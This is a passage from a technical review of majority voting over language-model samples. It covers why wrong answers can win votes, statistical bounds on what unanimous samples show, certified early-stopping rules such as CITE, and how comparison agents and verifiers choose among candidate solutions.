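Ideally, a user would vote only on the questions where voting helps. Bahuguna calculated that using the answer key to choose the best number of samples for each question would have given scores of 48.6% for Qwen and 44.0% for Llama. These figures are somewhat too high because Bahuguna used the same samples to choose the number and to score the result. Bahuguna then tested whether a rule that doesn't use the answer key could achieve some of this gain.

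One rule drew eight samples and accepted their most common answer if at least six agreed, and otherwise held a vote over 64 samples. Its accuracy was 36.8% for Qwen and 31.2% for Llama, within 0.2 points of always voting over 64, and it used 37% fewer samples for Qwen and 29% fewer for Llama. Bahuguna tried 22 settings for the number of samples and the threshold, and none did meaningfully better than always voting.

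Part of this failure follows from the rule itself. When six of eight samples agree, a vote over 64 samples will usually return the same answer, so accepting it early changes little. A better rule would have to identify the questions on which the leading answer is wrong, and agreement was a poor signal of that. Qwen's majority was right on 52.5% of the questions where at least 75% of all samples agreed, and on 33.9% of those where agreement was below half. For Llama, the figures were 28.6% and 30.4%. Bahuguna found no explanation for this and calls it an open problem.

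The other rule used token entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. The rule averaged the entropy over the tokens in four solutions, accepted their most common answer if the average was low, and otherwise voted over 64 samples. On the 151 questions with the necessary data, it too was about as accurate as always voting.

Average entropy failed because it mostly measured the wording of the solutions. A solution had 602 tokens on average, and only one of them was the answer letter. In a subset of 2,560 samples, leaving out the answer token changed the average entropy only from 0.2232 to 0.2237, even though the entropy at that token was much lower, at 0.0536.

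Bahuguna therefore looked at the answer token alone in a new set of Qwen samples, comparing the probability of the chosen letter with that of the next-best letter. If these probabilities reflected doubt, the margins should have been smaller in samples that disagreed with the majority. But even in those samples, the typical odds in favor of the chosen letter were at least 780 million to one. Bahuguna infers that the reasoning has already settled the answer by the time the model writes the letter, so the letter's probability is little evidence of whether the reasoning was sound.

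Across questions, a large margin was still slightly more common among correct samples (82.0%) than among incorrect ones (76.2%). The difference disappeared among samples for the same question, where a weighted vote would need it.

### Larger models, reasoning models and late-2026 models

Larger models make fewer mistakes overall, but the mistakes they repeat every time may not become rarer. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call an error self-consistent if 15 samples at temperature 0.5 and one answer at temperature 0 are all wrong and have the same meaning. They tested nine Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, on science and trivia questions. Errors that varied between samples were much less frequent in larger models. Self-consistent errors were about as frequent or slightly more so, and therefore made up a larger share of all errors.

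Methods that look for disagreement among samples cannot catch self-consistent errors, where the samples repeat the same wrong answer. Tan and colleagues tested one that measures how much the samples differ in meaning, using Llama-3.1-8B on science questions. When the errors varied between samples, it gave a wrong answer a higher error score than a right one 88% of the time. For self-consistent errors, it did so 46% of the time, slightly below the 50% expected by chance.

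Althoubi ran Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B with reasoning mode on and off, on five benchmarks with eight samples per problem. In all ten combinations of model and benchmark, two wrong samples for the same problem were more likely to have the same answer with reasoning on. For the 32B model on GPQA Diamond, the probability rose from 61% to 74%, compared with 33% if errors were spread evenly over the three wrong options. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems without answer options, the probability rose from 30% to 49%.

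Reasoning models solve more problems, so their remaining errors could come from problems with more tempting wrong answers. Althoubi checked this by keeping only problems with at least two errors with reasoning on and at least two with it off. Errors were still more concentrated with reasoning on in nine of the ten combinations, and the tenth had too few such problems to compare.

Reasoning also made wrong majorities rarer. On average, the share of problems on which fewer than half of the samples were correct fell from 36.9% to 13.6%. But the samples agreed more when the majority was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancel out in the benefit from voting. On MATH-500, a vote over eight samples closed about a quarter of the gap between single-sample accuracy and 100%, with or without reasoning.

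Evidence on the newest models is indirect. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) had several OpenAI models read records of failed agent runs and name the step at which each run went wrong. Over three passes, GPT-6 Astra named the same step every time for 18 of 20 runs, GPT-6.1 Sol for 15, GPT-5.5 for 10 and the older o3 for 5. Newer models were not always more consistent, since GPT-6 Luna also did so for only 10. Repetition did not establish where the fault was. In a larger set of 70 runs, the four main models all named the same step in only 8.

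*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measures how often 18 models answer easy questions correctly every time. The benchmark has 544 prompts in groups of four, each made up of one question and three close variants. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across repeated tries and variants. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) names GPT-6.2 Astra as the leader, with 92.4%.

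These scores do not measure how often a majority vote would be wrong, because a model that misses one try in four fails the strict test even though a vote over its samples would succeed. The five best models solved every group at least once in four tries, so some of their failures were probably occasional slips, which voting can correct. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers across all the models. If a model misreads the same detail of an image in every sample, voting would not correct the error.

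### A stable preference or dependent samples

Samples can agree strongly on a wrong answer for two reasons. The model may have a stable preference for that answer on that question, so that even independent samples often produce it. Or the samples in one batch may be more alike than this preference can explain, because they share something that changes from batch to batch. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses Ding's data to separate the two, treating one participant's 50 samples for a question as a batch.

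For each batch with a wrong majority, the researchers used other batches for the same question, model and prompting style to estimate how often the model gave the correct answer and each of the wrong ones. They then simulated batches of 50 independent draws with those frequencies, kept the ones in which a wrong answer won, and calculated their average agreement. If the average agreement were 0.80 in the real wrong batches and 0.72 in the simulated ones, the stable preference would account for 0.72/0.80, or 90%, of the observed agreement.

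In Ding's data, it accounted for 81% to 93% on GPQA and 59% to 78% on AIME, depending on the model and prompt. Differences between prompts could explain the whole remainder, although the data cannot establish that they do. Ding's participants wrote different prompts, and a prompt that favors one wrong answer affects all 50 samples in its batch. When Zhang, Tang and colleagues allowed the preference to vary between batches, the simulated agreement on AIME was higher than the real agreement. The remainder therefore does not show that samples from the same prompt influenced one another.

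Zhang, Tang and colleagues also collected their own samples from five open Qwen and Gemma models, using one fixed prompt and drawing four batches of 32 samples per question. The stable preference accounted for 100% to 106% of the agreement on both benchmarks. Values above 100% are possible because three other batches give only a rough estimate of the preference, and further simulations reproduced the excess. The result fits the explanation that differing prompts caused the remainder in Ding's data, but does not prove it, because the models and other sampling conditions also changed. Four of the five models also gave the correct AIME answer in fewer than 6% of samples.

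Drawing more samples from the same prompt will not change a model's stable preference for a wrong answer, but a different prompt may. The analysis does not explain why the model has this preference.

### What makes a wrong answer popular

The order of the answer options is one cause of wrong majorities that researchers have tested directly. Ding took 48 GPQA questions and drew 50 samples for each in the original order and in two random orders. The same option won in every order on only 35% of the questions for GPT-4.1 mini and 56% for GPT-4.1. Both models also chose the letter D only about 15% of the time, whatever text was there, compared with 25% for an even spread. After shuffling, majority accuracy fell from 50% to 29% for GPT-4.1 mini and from 46% to 39% for GPT-4.1, but the sample is too small to estimate this effect precisely.

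Option order therefore contributes to wrong majorities on multiple-choice tests, but it cannot be the only cause, because wrong majorities also occur on AIME problems, which have no options. When Zhang, Gondara and Novikova shuffled the options in their financial questions, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 still repeated some wrong answers in every order.

Sometimes the model's answer is reasonable and the test is at fault. *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) gives examples from a test in which models continue a sequence. One item used Fibonacci numbers modulo 10, which keeps only the last digit of each number. It showed only five terms, all below 10, so nothing distinguished it from the ordinary Fibonacci sequence, which is the natural continuation. Another item began like "Mary had a little lamb", and the models continued the rhyme. In both cases the models agreed on an answer that didn't match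 the key. Under one version of the test, 3 of 51 items had a simpler reading of this kind. In another item the key was wrong because the program that generated it repeated an arithmetic error in 15 terms.

GPQA may contain similar faults. On 6 of 46 questions, the answers from GPT-4.1 and all three Claude models differed from the key, and on one of these every model chose D when the key was B. Ding believes that a minority of the questions are ambiguous or have a wrong key, but gives no count. Such faults matter more as models improve. If 2% of a benchmark's keys are wrong, they could account for 4% of the apparent errors when a model misses half the questions, but 20% when it misses one in ten.

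Post-training is a plausible cause of high agreement. This is the stage at which developers train a model that has learned to predict text to follow instructions and solve tasks. Oh, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training*, compared 14 models before and after it on tasks that require several actions in a row. On WebShop, a simulated shopping task, they gave Google's Gemma-4-31B 128 attempts at each task:

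| Outcome over 128 attempts | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| always solved | 0.0% | 26.0% |
| sometimes solved | 87.6% | 30.0% |
| never solved | 12.4% | 44.0% |

Post-training made the model more reliable on some tasks, but the model then failed every attempt at many others that it had sometimes solved before. The two versions used different prompts and tool interfaces, so the comparison is not perfectly controlled. The comparison also records only success and failure, so it does not show whether the failed attempts all made the same mistake.

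*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) describes a more direct test, in which a model received a reward during training whenever its answer matched the majority of its own samples. The votes became steadily more concentrated, but the majority answer's accuracy stayed flat. The effect of training depends on the method, however. In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026), one method made the model more confident in its incorrect solutions than in its correct ones toward the end of the reasoning, and two others did not.

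Post-training may explain GPT-4.1's high agreement, but this is a conjecture, and Ding does not claim to have identified the cause. Training that only moves probability toward the leading answer also cannot explain why a wrong answer leads in the first place, because it never changes which answer leads. *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) uses this fact to test whether its training method does more than concentrate probability. The method turned more wrong majorities right than right majorities wrong, which concentration alone could not do.

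A misconception learned from the training data could make a wrong answer the most common one. Tan and colleagues suggest this as a possible cause of self-consistent errors, along with biases from later training, but they tested neither idea. The evidence is indirect. In Ding's data, there were wrong answers with high agreement on 28% of the GPQA questions when GPT-4.1 was used, and this held for every participant who tested the question, despite their different prompts. Different models also often choose the same wrong option, as *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found for legal questions. A common misconception would produce this pattern, but so would a faulty answer key or a wrong option written to look plausible.

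A tempting shortcut, such as stopping at the first triple on Problem 11, can have the same effect without any false belief. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) suggests that something similar happens with clinical questions. Across six models, more consistent answers tended to come with explanations that scored lower for faithfulness, which is how well an explanation reflects what determined the answer (rank correlation −0.47). A stable shortcut would explain this, but a correlation cannot show that the models used one. A more direct test would change the question so that the shortcut leads to a different answer and check whether the majority gives that answer.

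## What a few samples can show about correctness

Five samples give a user direct evidence of which answer the model produces most often on a problem, but not of whether that answer is correct. With more samples, a vote converges on the most common answer, whether it is right or wrong. To judge whether that answer is correct without an answer key, the user has to know how often the most common answer is right on similar problems, and measuring that requires problems with known answers.

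### Independent samples with shared errors

Suppose a model is right 80% of the time on a benchmark and gives the same answer to a new problem five times. The probability that all five samples are wrong is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%, only if the model has the same 80% chance of being right on every problem. If it always solves 80% of the problems and never solves the other 20%, all five samples are wrong on 20% of problems, and the last four provide no evidence of correctness beyond the first.

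Samples for the same problem are independent given that problem, but across a whole benchmark their errors are correlated because they share the problem's difficulty.

Statisticians measure this with the intraclass correlation, ρ, which is the share of the variance in results that comes from differences between problems. For estimating a model's average behavior, n samples on one problem are worth only

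n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

samples on different problems. This number never exceeds 1/ρ, however large n is.

*Realized versus Population Reliability* (Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe, 2026) estimated ρ for Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model from 2025, using 30 samples per problem. It took the leading answer from the first 10 samples and recorded whether each of the other 20 matched it. The correlation was 0.44 on 300 GSM8K problems and 0.48 on 150 AIME problems. At these values, even unlimited samples on one problem would give only about as much information as two samples on different problems. The study measured agreement with the leading answer, so the correlation for correctness may differ.

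For a fixed total number of samples, taking one sample on each of as many problems as possible gives the most precise estimate of a model's average. With ρ at 0.48, five samples on each of 30 problems (150 in total) give about as precise an estimate as 51 samples on different problems. For a claim about a single problem, every independent sample counts in full. But if software generates the opening of a solution once and branches several samples from it, those samples are not independent, because a bad opening can spoil all of them.

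### What unanimous samples imply about the model

If the model gives an answer with probability p, all n samples give that answer with probability pⁿ. When all n samples agree, the 95% lower confidence bound on p is 0.05^(1/n), because a smaller p would produce that agreement less than 5% of the time.

| Number of samples | Lower bound on p if all agree | Chance of missing an answer with probability 0.1 |
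|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.37 | 73% |
| 5 | 0.55 | 59% |
| 10 | 0.74 | 35% |
| 30 | 0.90 | 4% |

Three unanimous samples are thus compatible with an answer that the model gives only 37% of the time. Five raise the lower bound above one half. Five are also evidence that the unanimous answer is more likely than any particular rival. If a named rival were at least as likely, the unanimous answer would have a probability of at most one half, and five in a row would occur at most 1 time in 32 (3.1%). Four in a row could occur 1 time in 16 (6.3%), which misses the usual 5% standard.

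These bounds apply only to an answer chosen before sampling. If the user picks the answer from the same samples, any possible answer could produce a misleading streak, and the chance that the lower bound is too high can reach 7% with five samples and 12% with three. To avoid this, the user can take the answer from one pilot sample and count only the later ones.

The last column of the table matters for a comparison agent. If the correct answer has a probability of 0.1, five samples miss it 59% of the time, leaving the agent no correct candidate to choose. It takes 29 samples to bring the chance of missing it below 5%. Five matching samples are therefore good evidence that no other answer is as common, but they could easily have missed a less common answer that is correct.

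### From agreement to the chance of being right

The next step needs some knowledge of how often the model's favorite is right. Take a made-up collection of problems on which the model behaves in one of three ways:

- On 60% of the problems, it gives the right answer with probability 0.9.
- On 20%, it gives one particular wrong answer with probability 0.9.
- On the other 20%, it wavers. Its top answer has a probability of only 0.4 and is right half the time.

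All remaining probability is scattered over wrong answers that hardly ever repeat. A single sample is then right 58% of the time.

The chance that five samples on a problem from this collection all agree is 0.9⁵, or 59%, if the model strongly favors one answer, and 0.4⁵, or 1%, if it doesn't. Weighting these chances by each type's share of the problems gives five identical right answers on 35.5% of all problems and five identical wrong answers on 11.9%. A unanimous answer is therefore right with probability 35.5 / (35.5 + 11.9), or about 0.75.

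| Votes for the leading answer | Chance that it is right |
|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 58% |
| 3 of 5 | 64% |
| 4 of 5 | 74% |
| 5 of 5 | 75% |
| 10 of 10 | 75% |

Five matching votes out of five are stronger evidence of a correct answer than three, but nearly all of the gain comes from ruling out the problems on which the model wavers. The other two groups produce unanimous samples equally often, so the odds between them stay at 60 to 20 however many samples agree. The limit on the chance that a unanimous answer is correct is 60 / (60 + 20), or 75%.

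The limit changes with the mix of problems. If the model strongly favored the right answer on 30% of problems and a wrong answer on 50%, the same five unanimous samples would be right less than 40% of the time. Differences in this mix probably explain much of why measured error rates at high agreement vary between benchmarks.

The limit of 75% also depends on the model giving its favorite answer equally often whether that answer is right or wrong. If it gave right favorites with probability 0.99 and wrong ones still with 0.9, five unanimous samples would raise the chance of being right to 83%, and ten would raise it to 89%. Further agreement would keep adding evidence, but a user can learn whether a model behaves this way only by checking its answers on problems with known solutions.

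### Stopping early

A fixed number of samples can be more than an easy problem needs and too few when the top answers are close in votes. *CITE* (Ota, Iwase and colleagues, 2026) reviews several rules for deciding after each sample whether to draw another. Adaptive-Consistency, for example, uses the votes so far to estimate how likely the leading answer is to stay ahead. Early-Stopping Self-Consistency stops when the answers in a recent window of samples vary little. These rules aim to balance accuracy against computation, but they do not bound the chance of stopping on an answer other than the one the model is most likely to give.

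An ordinary significance test does not guarantee this bound if the user repeats it as samples arrive. Suppose two answers are equally likely, and a user tests whether a particular one leads, first after five samples and again after eight. That answer has a 3.1% chance of getting all five votes and a 3.5% chance of getting at least seven of eight, so either result is significant at the 5% level. But the chance of at least one of these results is 13 in 256, or 5.1%. Further tests raise this chance, and if the user keeps testing indefinitely, a false alarm is certain eventually.

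Komiyama and colleagues use a Bayes factor to decide when to stop. It compares how well two hypotheses explain the votes: that the current leader is the modal answer, and that it is not. They approximate it as

BF = s × P / (1 − P),

where s is the number of different answers seen so far and P is the probability, given the votes, that the leader is the modal answer. To estimate P, the software simulates many sets of answer probabilities that fit the votes and counts how often the leader comes out on top. A parameter α reserves some probability for answers that have not appeared yet. Sampling stops when the Bayes factor reaches a chosen threshold or the number of samples reaches a cap.

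With the researchers' setting of α = 0.3, three identical answers give a Bayes factor of about 89, while a three-to-one split gives about 8. The approximation is meant for larger pools. It gives 14 for a single sample, so a user who chose a threshold of 10 would stop after the first sample on every problem. In the researchers' tests, with a cap of 100 samples, the rule matched the accuracy of fixed-size votes with substantially fewer samples. The researchers prove that the rule returns the modal answer as the threshold and the cap grow without limit, but they give no bound on how often it stops on another answer when the threshold is finite.

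Liu and colleagues' rule can stop sampling, continue, or refuse to answer if the remaining budget looks too small to decide the vote. With Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K, a practical version without a proven error bound drew 22.3% fewer samples than a fixed vote over eight and refused 18.8% of the questions. On MATH, where it refused many of the difficult questions, 82.5% of the answers it did give were correct.

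The simulations also show that very small pools can be misleading. If the first few samples are identical, their estimated variance is zero, and a naive formula then implies that the estimate is exact. A version with this flaw, which could stop after two samples, wrongly reported a wide gap between the two leading answers in about a third of runs. A corrected version made this error in none of 200,000 runs.

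### The Martingale Majority Certificate

Some newer rules bound the chance of a false stop, no matter how often the user checks the results. They treat sampling as a series of bets, in which a gambler starts with one dollar and bets before each sample that it will give the leading answer. If that answer is not really ahead, the bets are fair at best, and by Ville's inequality (1939), the chance of ever reaching 1/ε dollars is at most ε. For example, the chance of ever reaching 20 dollars is at most 5%. Reaching that amount is therefore evidence that the answer is ahead.

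A gambler who bets everything each time doubles the money with each win and has 32 dollars after five wins, which corresponds to the 1-in-32 chance calculated above. But a single vote for the rival leaves nothing to bet with. A gambler who bets half the money each time multiplies it by 1.5 with a win and by 0.5 with a loss. This gambler needs eight wins in a row to pass 20 dollars, but can recover from a loss.

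*Certified Self-Consistency* (Cordero-Encinar and Duncan, 2025) uses two bets of this kind in its Martingale Majority Certificate. The software records the leader and the runner-up before each new sample. The first bet is on the leader against the runner-up, and samples with any other answer leave it unchanged. The second is on the leader against all the remaining answers combined. Sampling stops when both bets have reached 1/ε. The stakes can average over a range of sizes or adapt to the votes so far.

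The second bet tests whether the leader is more likely than all the answers outside the top two combined. If it is, it is also more likely than each of them, so they don't need separate tests. But this condition is stricter than necessary. A leader with a probability of 0.35 is the modal answer if the runner-up has 0.20 and the remaining 0.45 is spread over hundreds of answers, yet it fails the condition because 0.35 is less than 0.45.

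Cordero-Encinar and Duncan tested the rule on MATH-500 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small model from 2024, allowing up to 100 samples per problem. With ε = 0.1, it used 74.9 samples on average and answered 62.2% of the problems correctly, the same as with all 100 samples. When the samples ran out before both bets had succeeded, the software returned the leading answer without a certificate. The 10% limit applies only to the chance of certifying an answer that is not the modal one. About 38% of the returned answers were wrong, which is consistent with that limit because the modal answer is often wrong. In one passage, Cordero-Encinar and Duncan write that enough samples guarantee a "correct" majority vote, but they prove only that the vote returns the modal answer.

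### The three tests in CITE

Ota and colleagues designed CITE for problems with many possible answers, some of which may not have appeared in the samples yet. The user names a target answer and an error limit ε before sampling starts. CITE combines three tests, each with an error limit of ε/3.

The first is a bet on the target against its most frequent rival. If the target has N votes, the rival has M and the gambler stakes a fraction λ each time, the money stands at

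(1 + λ)ᴺ × (1 − λ)ᴹ.

CITE averages this over several values of λ, and the average must reach 3/ε, which is 60 if ε is 5%.

The second test calculates a lower bound on the target's probability. This bound resembles the one for unanimous samples, but it also works when some votes go to other answers, and it stays valid no matter how often the user checks the votes.

The third calculates an upper bound on the probability of any answer that has not appeared. An answer with probability u stays unseen for t samples with probability (1 − u)ᵗ. CITE takes as its bound the smallest u for which

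(1 − u)ᵗ / u ≤ ε/3.

Dividing by u accounts for the many rare answers that could be missing from the samples. With ε at 5%, the bound is 0.60 after 5 samples, 0.35 after 12 and 0.12 after 50.

CITE certifies the target once the bet has succeeded and the lower bound on the target's probability is above the upper bound for unseen answers. If no rival has appeared, only the bounds matter. Certification is unlikely to be wrong because the bet would probably fail against a stronger rival that had already appeared, and the bounds make it almost certain that any unseen answer is less probable than the target.

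The third test lets CITE avoid the Martingale Majority Certificate's strict condition. In a simulation where the leading answer had a probability of 0.35 and the runner-up 0.20, CITE certified the leader within 512 samples in 93% of runs. The Martingale Majority Certificate did so in at most 0.2% of runs, even with 2,048 samples.

Ota and colleagues also compared the two rules on real samples from Qwen3-30B, an open model from 2025, with ε at 5%. The benchmarks were the 2026 AIME, the olympiad questions from FrontierScience, and ER-REASON, a set of emergency-room decisions.

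| Benchmark | CITE certifies within 64 samples | CITE certifies within 1,024 | Older rule certifies within 1,024 | Average samples when CITE certifies (limit 1,024) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 | 72% | 94% | 80% | 114 |
| FrontierScience | 29% | 56% | 28% | 436 |
| ER-REASON | 98% | 100% | 100% | 12 |

On ER-REASON, the model nearly always gave the same answer each time it was sampled on a question, and the older rule needed slightly fewer samples (9) than the newer one. Even with this much agreement, both rules need more than five samples because they account for checking the results repeatedly and for the possibility that an answer outside the top two is the real leader. On FrontierScience, the usual number of samples would seldom be enough for a certificate.

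These tests made CITE's task easier in one respect, because the target was the most frequent answer in a stored set of 1,000 samples. In practice, the user has to pick a target from a few pilot samples, and a poor choice will usually receive no certificate. When the researchers made the runner-up the target, the rate of false certificates never exceeded 1.2%, except for one combination of model and benchmark, where it reached 5.2%.

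Ota and colleagues write that CITE's guarantee is "distinct from answer correctness". If CITE certifies the leading answer to an emergency-room case after 12 samples, that answer is unlikely to have won by chance, but it could still be a mistake that the model makes every time.

Certifying the leading answer on individual problems does not certify the model as a whole, either. In the AIME test of Claude Haiku 4.5, a betting rule with a 5% error limit certified the leading answer on 24% of the problems. Yet the leading answer received less than half of the later samples on average, and it was correct on 38% of all problems. Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe therefore also used a version that treats each problem, not each sample, as one observation. This version did not certify that the model gives its leading answer more than half the time on average.

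### What checked answers add

Finding out how often the chosen answer is right requires checking the answers to some problems. These problems should be picked at random from the kind the user cares about, and the answers should be sampled and selected exactly as they will be in use. A claim about unanimous answers should be tested only on problems where all the samples agree.

If the true error rate were 5%, the chance of finding no error in 59 checked cases would be 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%. So 59 cases without an error show, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is below 5%. If the check finds one error, showing this takes 93 cases, and with two errors it takes 124. Showing that the error rate is below 1% takes 299 cases without an error. In the made-up collection above, five samples agree on about 47% of the problems, so a user would need to sample about 125 problems to find 59 with unanimous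 answers.

Far fewer cases are enough to expose a high error rate. If a quarter of the unanimous answers are wrong, as in that collection, ten checked cases will contain at least one error 94% of the time.

These numbers apply when the user fixes the number of cases in advance. Checking more cases until the result looks good has the same flaw as repeated testing during sampling. *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (Li and Long, 2026) derives bounds that remain valid even if the user looks at the results after every case and picks the best of several methods. The table compares these bounds for three methods with the ordinary bound for one method and a fixed number of cases. All are 95% confidence upper bounds on the error rate when no errors have been observed.

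| Checked cases | One method, fixed number of cases | Best of three methods, any stopping time |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 17.1% | 52.1% |
| 256 | 1.2% | 7.0% |
| 1,024 | 0.3% | 2.1% |

Most of the difference comes from letting the user stop at any time, and little comes from having three methods. The bounds are also conservative on real data. For GPT-4.1 mini on GSM8K, the bound was 10.9%, while a vote over five samples was wrong on 3.9% of both the 659 checked problems and the 660 others.

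The standard error of an accuracy p measured on n problems is √(p(1 − p)/n). For an accuracy near 50% on 30 problems, the number in a year's two AIME exams, the standard error is about 9 percentage points, so a 95% interval extends about 18 points on either side. More samples per problem give a more precise result for those 30 problems, but leave the uncertainty about how the method would do on other problems. Lowering the standard error to 2 points takes about 625 problems, far more than many published comparisons use.

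Recording only whether each stored sample is right or wrong is enough to calculate single-sample and oracle accuracy, but the accuracy of a vote also depends on which wrong samples give the same answer. Gui, Chen and Shen (2026), in *Which Answers Agree?*, give the example of 20 stored samples, eight of them correct. If nine of the 20 are drawn at random for each vote, the expected accuracy is 20.5% when all 12 wrong samples give the same answer and 97.8% when they all give different ones.

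If the log also records how many samples gave each answer, no such uncertainty remains. Gui and colleagues describe a method that calculates the exact average accuracy of a vote over every possible subset of the stored samples. A user with 20 samples per problem can then find the expected accuracy of votes over 3, 5 or 9 samples without generating more. This removes the luck of drawing a few subsets at random, but the number of problems still limits how well the result generalizes to other problems.

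### Comparing two selection methods

It is best to test a comparison agent and a majority vote on the same candidate pools. On most problems they will both be right or both be wrong, so the comparison depends on how often the agent recovers a correct answer that lost the vote (a win) and how often it rejects a correct answer that won (a loss).

The sign test uses only these two counts. If the methods are equally good, each problem that only one of them gets right is equally likely to be a win or a loss. The probability of six wins and no losses, or the reverse, is then 2 × (1/2)⁶, or 0.03, which is below the usual significance threshold of 0.05. With six wins and one loss, the probability of a result at least that uneven is 2 × (7 + 1)/2⁷, or 0.125. A result with one loss needs at least eight wins to be significant, and a result with two losses needs at least ten.

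Pairing results by problem can reveal a real difference on a small set. Suppose a vote solves 15 of 30 problems, and an agent solves the same 15 and six more. If the accuracies of 50% and 70% are compared as though they came from separate groups of problems, chance would produce a gap this large about 11% of the time. The sign test, which uses only the six problems where the methods differ, lowers that probability to 3%.

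Thirty problems can be too few to show that an agent is better than majority vote, even if the agent picks the correct answer whenever it is present. In Ma and Zhang's pools, the correct answer was present but outnumbered on 9.3% of problems. At that rate, an agent could beat the vote on about three problems out of 30, and three wins without a loss give a p-value of 0.25. A perfect agent would need a set of about 65 problems to average six wins.

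Smaller differences require much larger sets of problems. For Qwen2.5-7B, Li and Long compared a vote over nine samples with a single sample, using a paired method that allows the results to be checked repeatedly as they accumulate. The method needed 935 problems on GSM8K and 397 on MATH-500 to establish that the vote was better. Waiting until the separate error bounds for the vote and the single sample stopped overlapping would have required about 21,000 and 9,400 problems.

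Trying many methods on the same problems and reporting only the best result makes the chosen method look better than it is. Li and Long measured this on stored samples by repeatedly choosing the best method on 150 random problems and testing it on the rest. An ordinary upper bound on the error rate should be too low about 5% of the time, and for methods fixed in advance it was close to that on average. The bound was too low in 8% to 9% of trials when they chose only the number of samples, and in about 22% when they chose among 25 or 27 combinations of prompt, temperature, number of samples and other settings. Testing the chosen method once more on new problems avoids this bias.

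## How a comparison agent chooses

Designs for choosing a solution by reading differ in how many candidates go into one model call, what the call returns, and how the results of many calls are combined. The table lists the main designs and the number of calls each needs for a pool of 64 candidates, with one judgment per step. Repeating the judgments multiplies the number of calls.

| Design | One call reads | One call returns | Calls for 64 candidates | Main weakness |
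|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring each solution alone | one solution | a verdict or score | 64 | accepts too many plausible errors |
| Comparing all pairs | two solutions | the better one | 2,016 | cost |
| Pairwise knockout | two solutions | the better one | 63, in six rounds | one misjudgment can eliminate a correct solution |
| Bradley–Terry ranking, ten random opponents each | two solutions | the better one | 320 | ranks stay noisy if opponents are few |
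| 16-way knockout | up to 16 solutions | the best one | 5, in two rounds | long prompts |
| Writing a new solution | several solutions | another solution | 1, if all candidates fit | can lose a correct candidate |

### Scoring one solution at a time

*GenSelect* (Toshniwal, Sorokin and colleagues, 2025) prompted a verifier to check one solution at a time for its calculations, logic and any special cases, and to finish with a yes or a no. A single verdict per candidate leaves many candidates tied, so the software usually collects several for each and averages them. With N candidates and M verdicts each, this takes N × M calls, which can all run at the same time.

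Verifiers of this kind tend to accept wrong solutions. Zhao and colleagues collected cases from the errors left over in their experiments with Gemini 1.5 Pro and tested other models on them. OpenAI's GPT-4o accepted 76.5% of the correct solutions but rejected only 31.0% of the wrong ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted 89.6% of the correct solutions and rejected 22.5% of the wrong ones. An early reasoning model, o1-preview, accepted every correct solution and rejected 68.8% of the wrong ones. All three models date from 2024, and the cases were unusually hard. But if a verifier accepts most wrong solutions, its scores cannot separate the candidates at the top of the ranking.

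Singh, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *V1* that scores from separate calls also lack a common scale. A model may give a wrong solution 8 out of 10 in one call and a right one 7 in another, even though it would choose the right one if given both together.

### Why comparing solutions can help

If a problem has one correct answer and two solutions give different answers, at least one solution contains an error. The step where they diverge is a good place to look for it. On Problem 11, for instance, checking that (0, 100, 200) meets both conditions is enough to refute the popular answer of 1. Zhao and colleagues argue that differences between solutions are useful hints because language models often miss errors in a long text but can identify them when told where to look.

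Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *OpenDeepThink*, tested two ways of judging programs on 500 pairs of programs for competition problems. Comparing the two programs in a pair gave the right verdict 86% of the time, while judging them separately did so 59% of the time.

The difference was much smaller when the isolated judge got more calls. Zhou and colleagues drew 20 programs from Gemini 3.1 Pro for each of 64 hard problems and had the same model choose among them. The expected share of correct choices was 26% with 280 isolated judgments per problem and 23% with 40 comparisons. In this test, comparison reached similar accuracy with a seventh of the calls, although the model had to read two programs in each call.

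A weak judge may gain nothing from seeing two solutions. Zhao and colleagues also presented their difficult cases as pairs of one right and one wrong solution. GPT-4o picked the right one 43.2% of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 56.1%, compared with 50% for guessing, while o1-preview reached 84.5%. Comparison also loses its main advantage when both solutions make the same mistake, because the judge can't find that mistake by looking for where the solutions differ.

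### Sampling, verifying and breaking ties

The algorithm of Zhao and colleagues combines isolated scoring with comparison:

1. The model writes 200 solutions to the problem.
2. It checks each solution 50 times. In each check, it rewrites the solution as a theorem with supporting lemmas and proofs, looks for errors, and gives a verdict of 0 or 1. The average verdict is the solution's score.
3. If the three best solutions score within 0.05 of one another and disagree on the answer, the model compares them in pairs. It finds the points where two solutions diverge and decides which side is right at each. The software repeats every comparison 100 times and returns the solution that wins the most pairings.

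If there is no near-tie, the software skips the third step and returns the highest-scoring solution. The table shows how many problems Gemini 1.5 Pro solved with and without the comparisons.

| Benchmark | Problems | Vote over 200 | Scores only | Scores and comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, second paper | 15 | 4 | 7 | 8 |
| MATH | 500 | 460 | 457 | 467 |
| LiveBench Math | 200 | 118 | 125 | 135 |
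| LiveBench Reasoning | 140 | 75 | 94 | 97 |

On MATH, the scores alone did slightly worse than the vote. The three best solutions had an average score of nearly 0.9, so the scores barely distinguished them, and the comparisons added ten correct answers. On LiveBench Reasoning, a set of logic puzzles and spatial problems, most of the gain came from the scores. These results all come from single runs of a model that newer ones have long outperformed, and a difference of one AIME problem means little.

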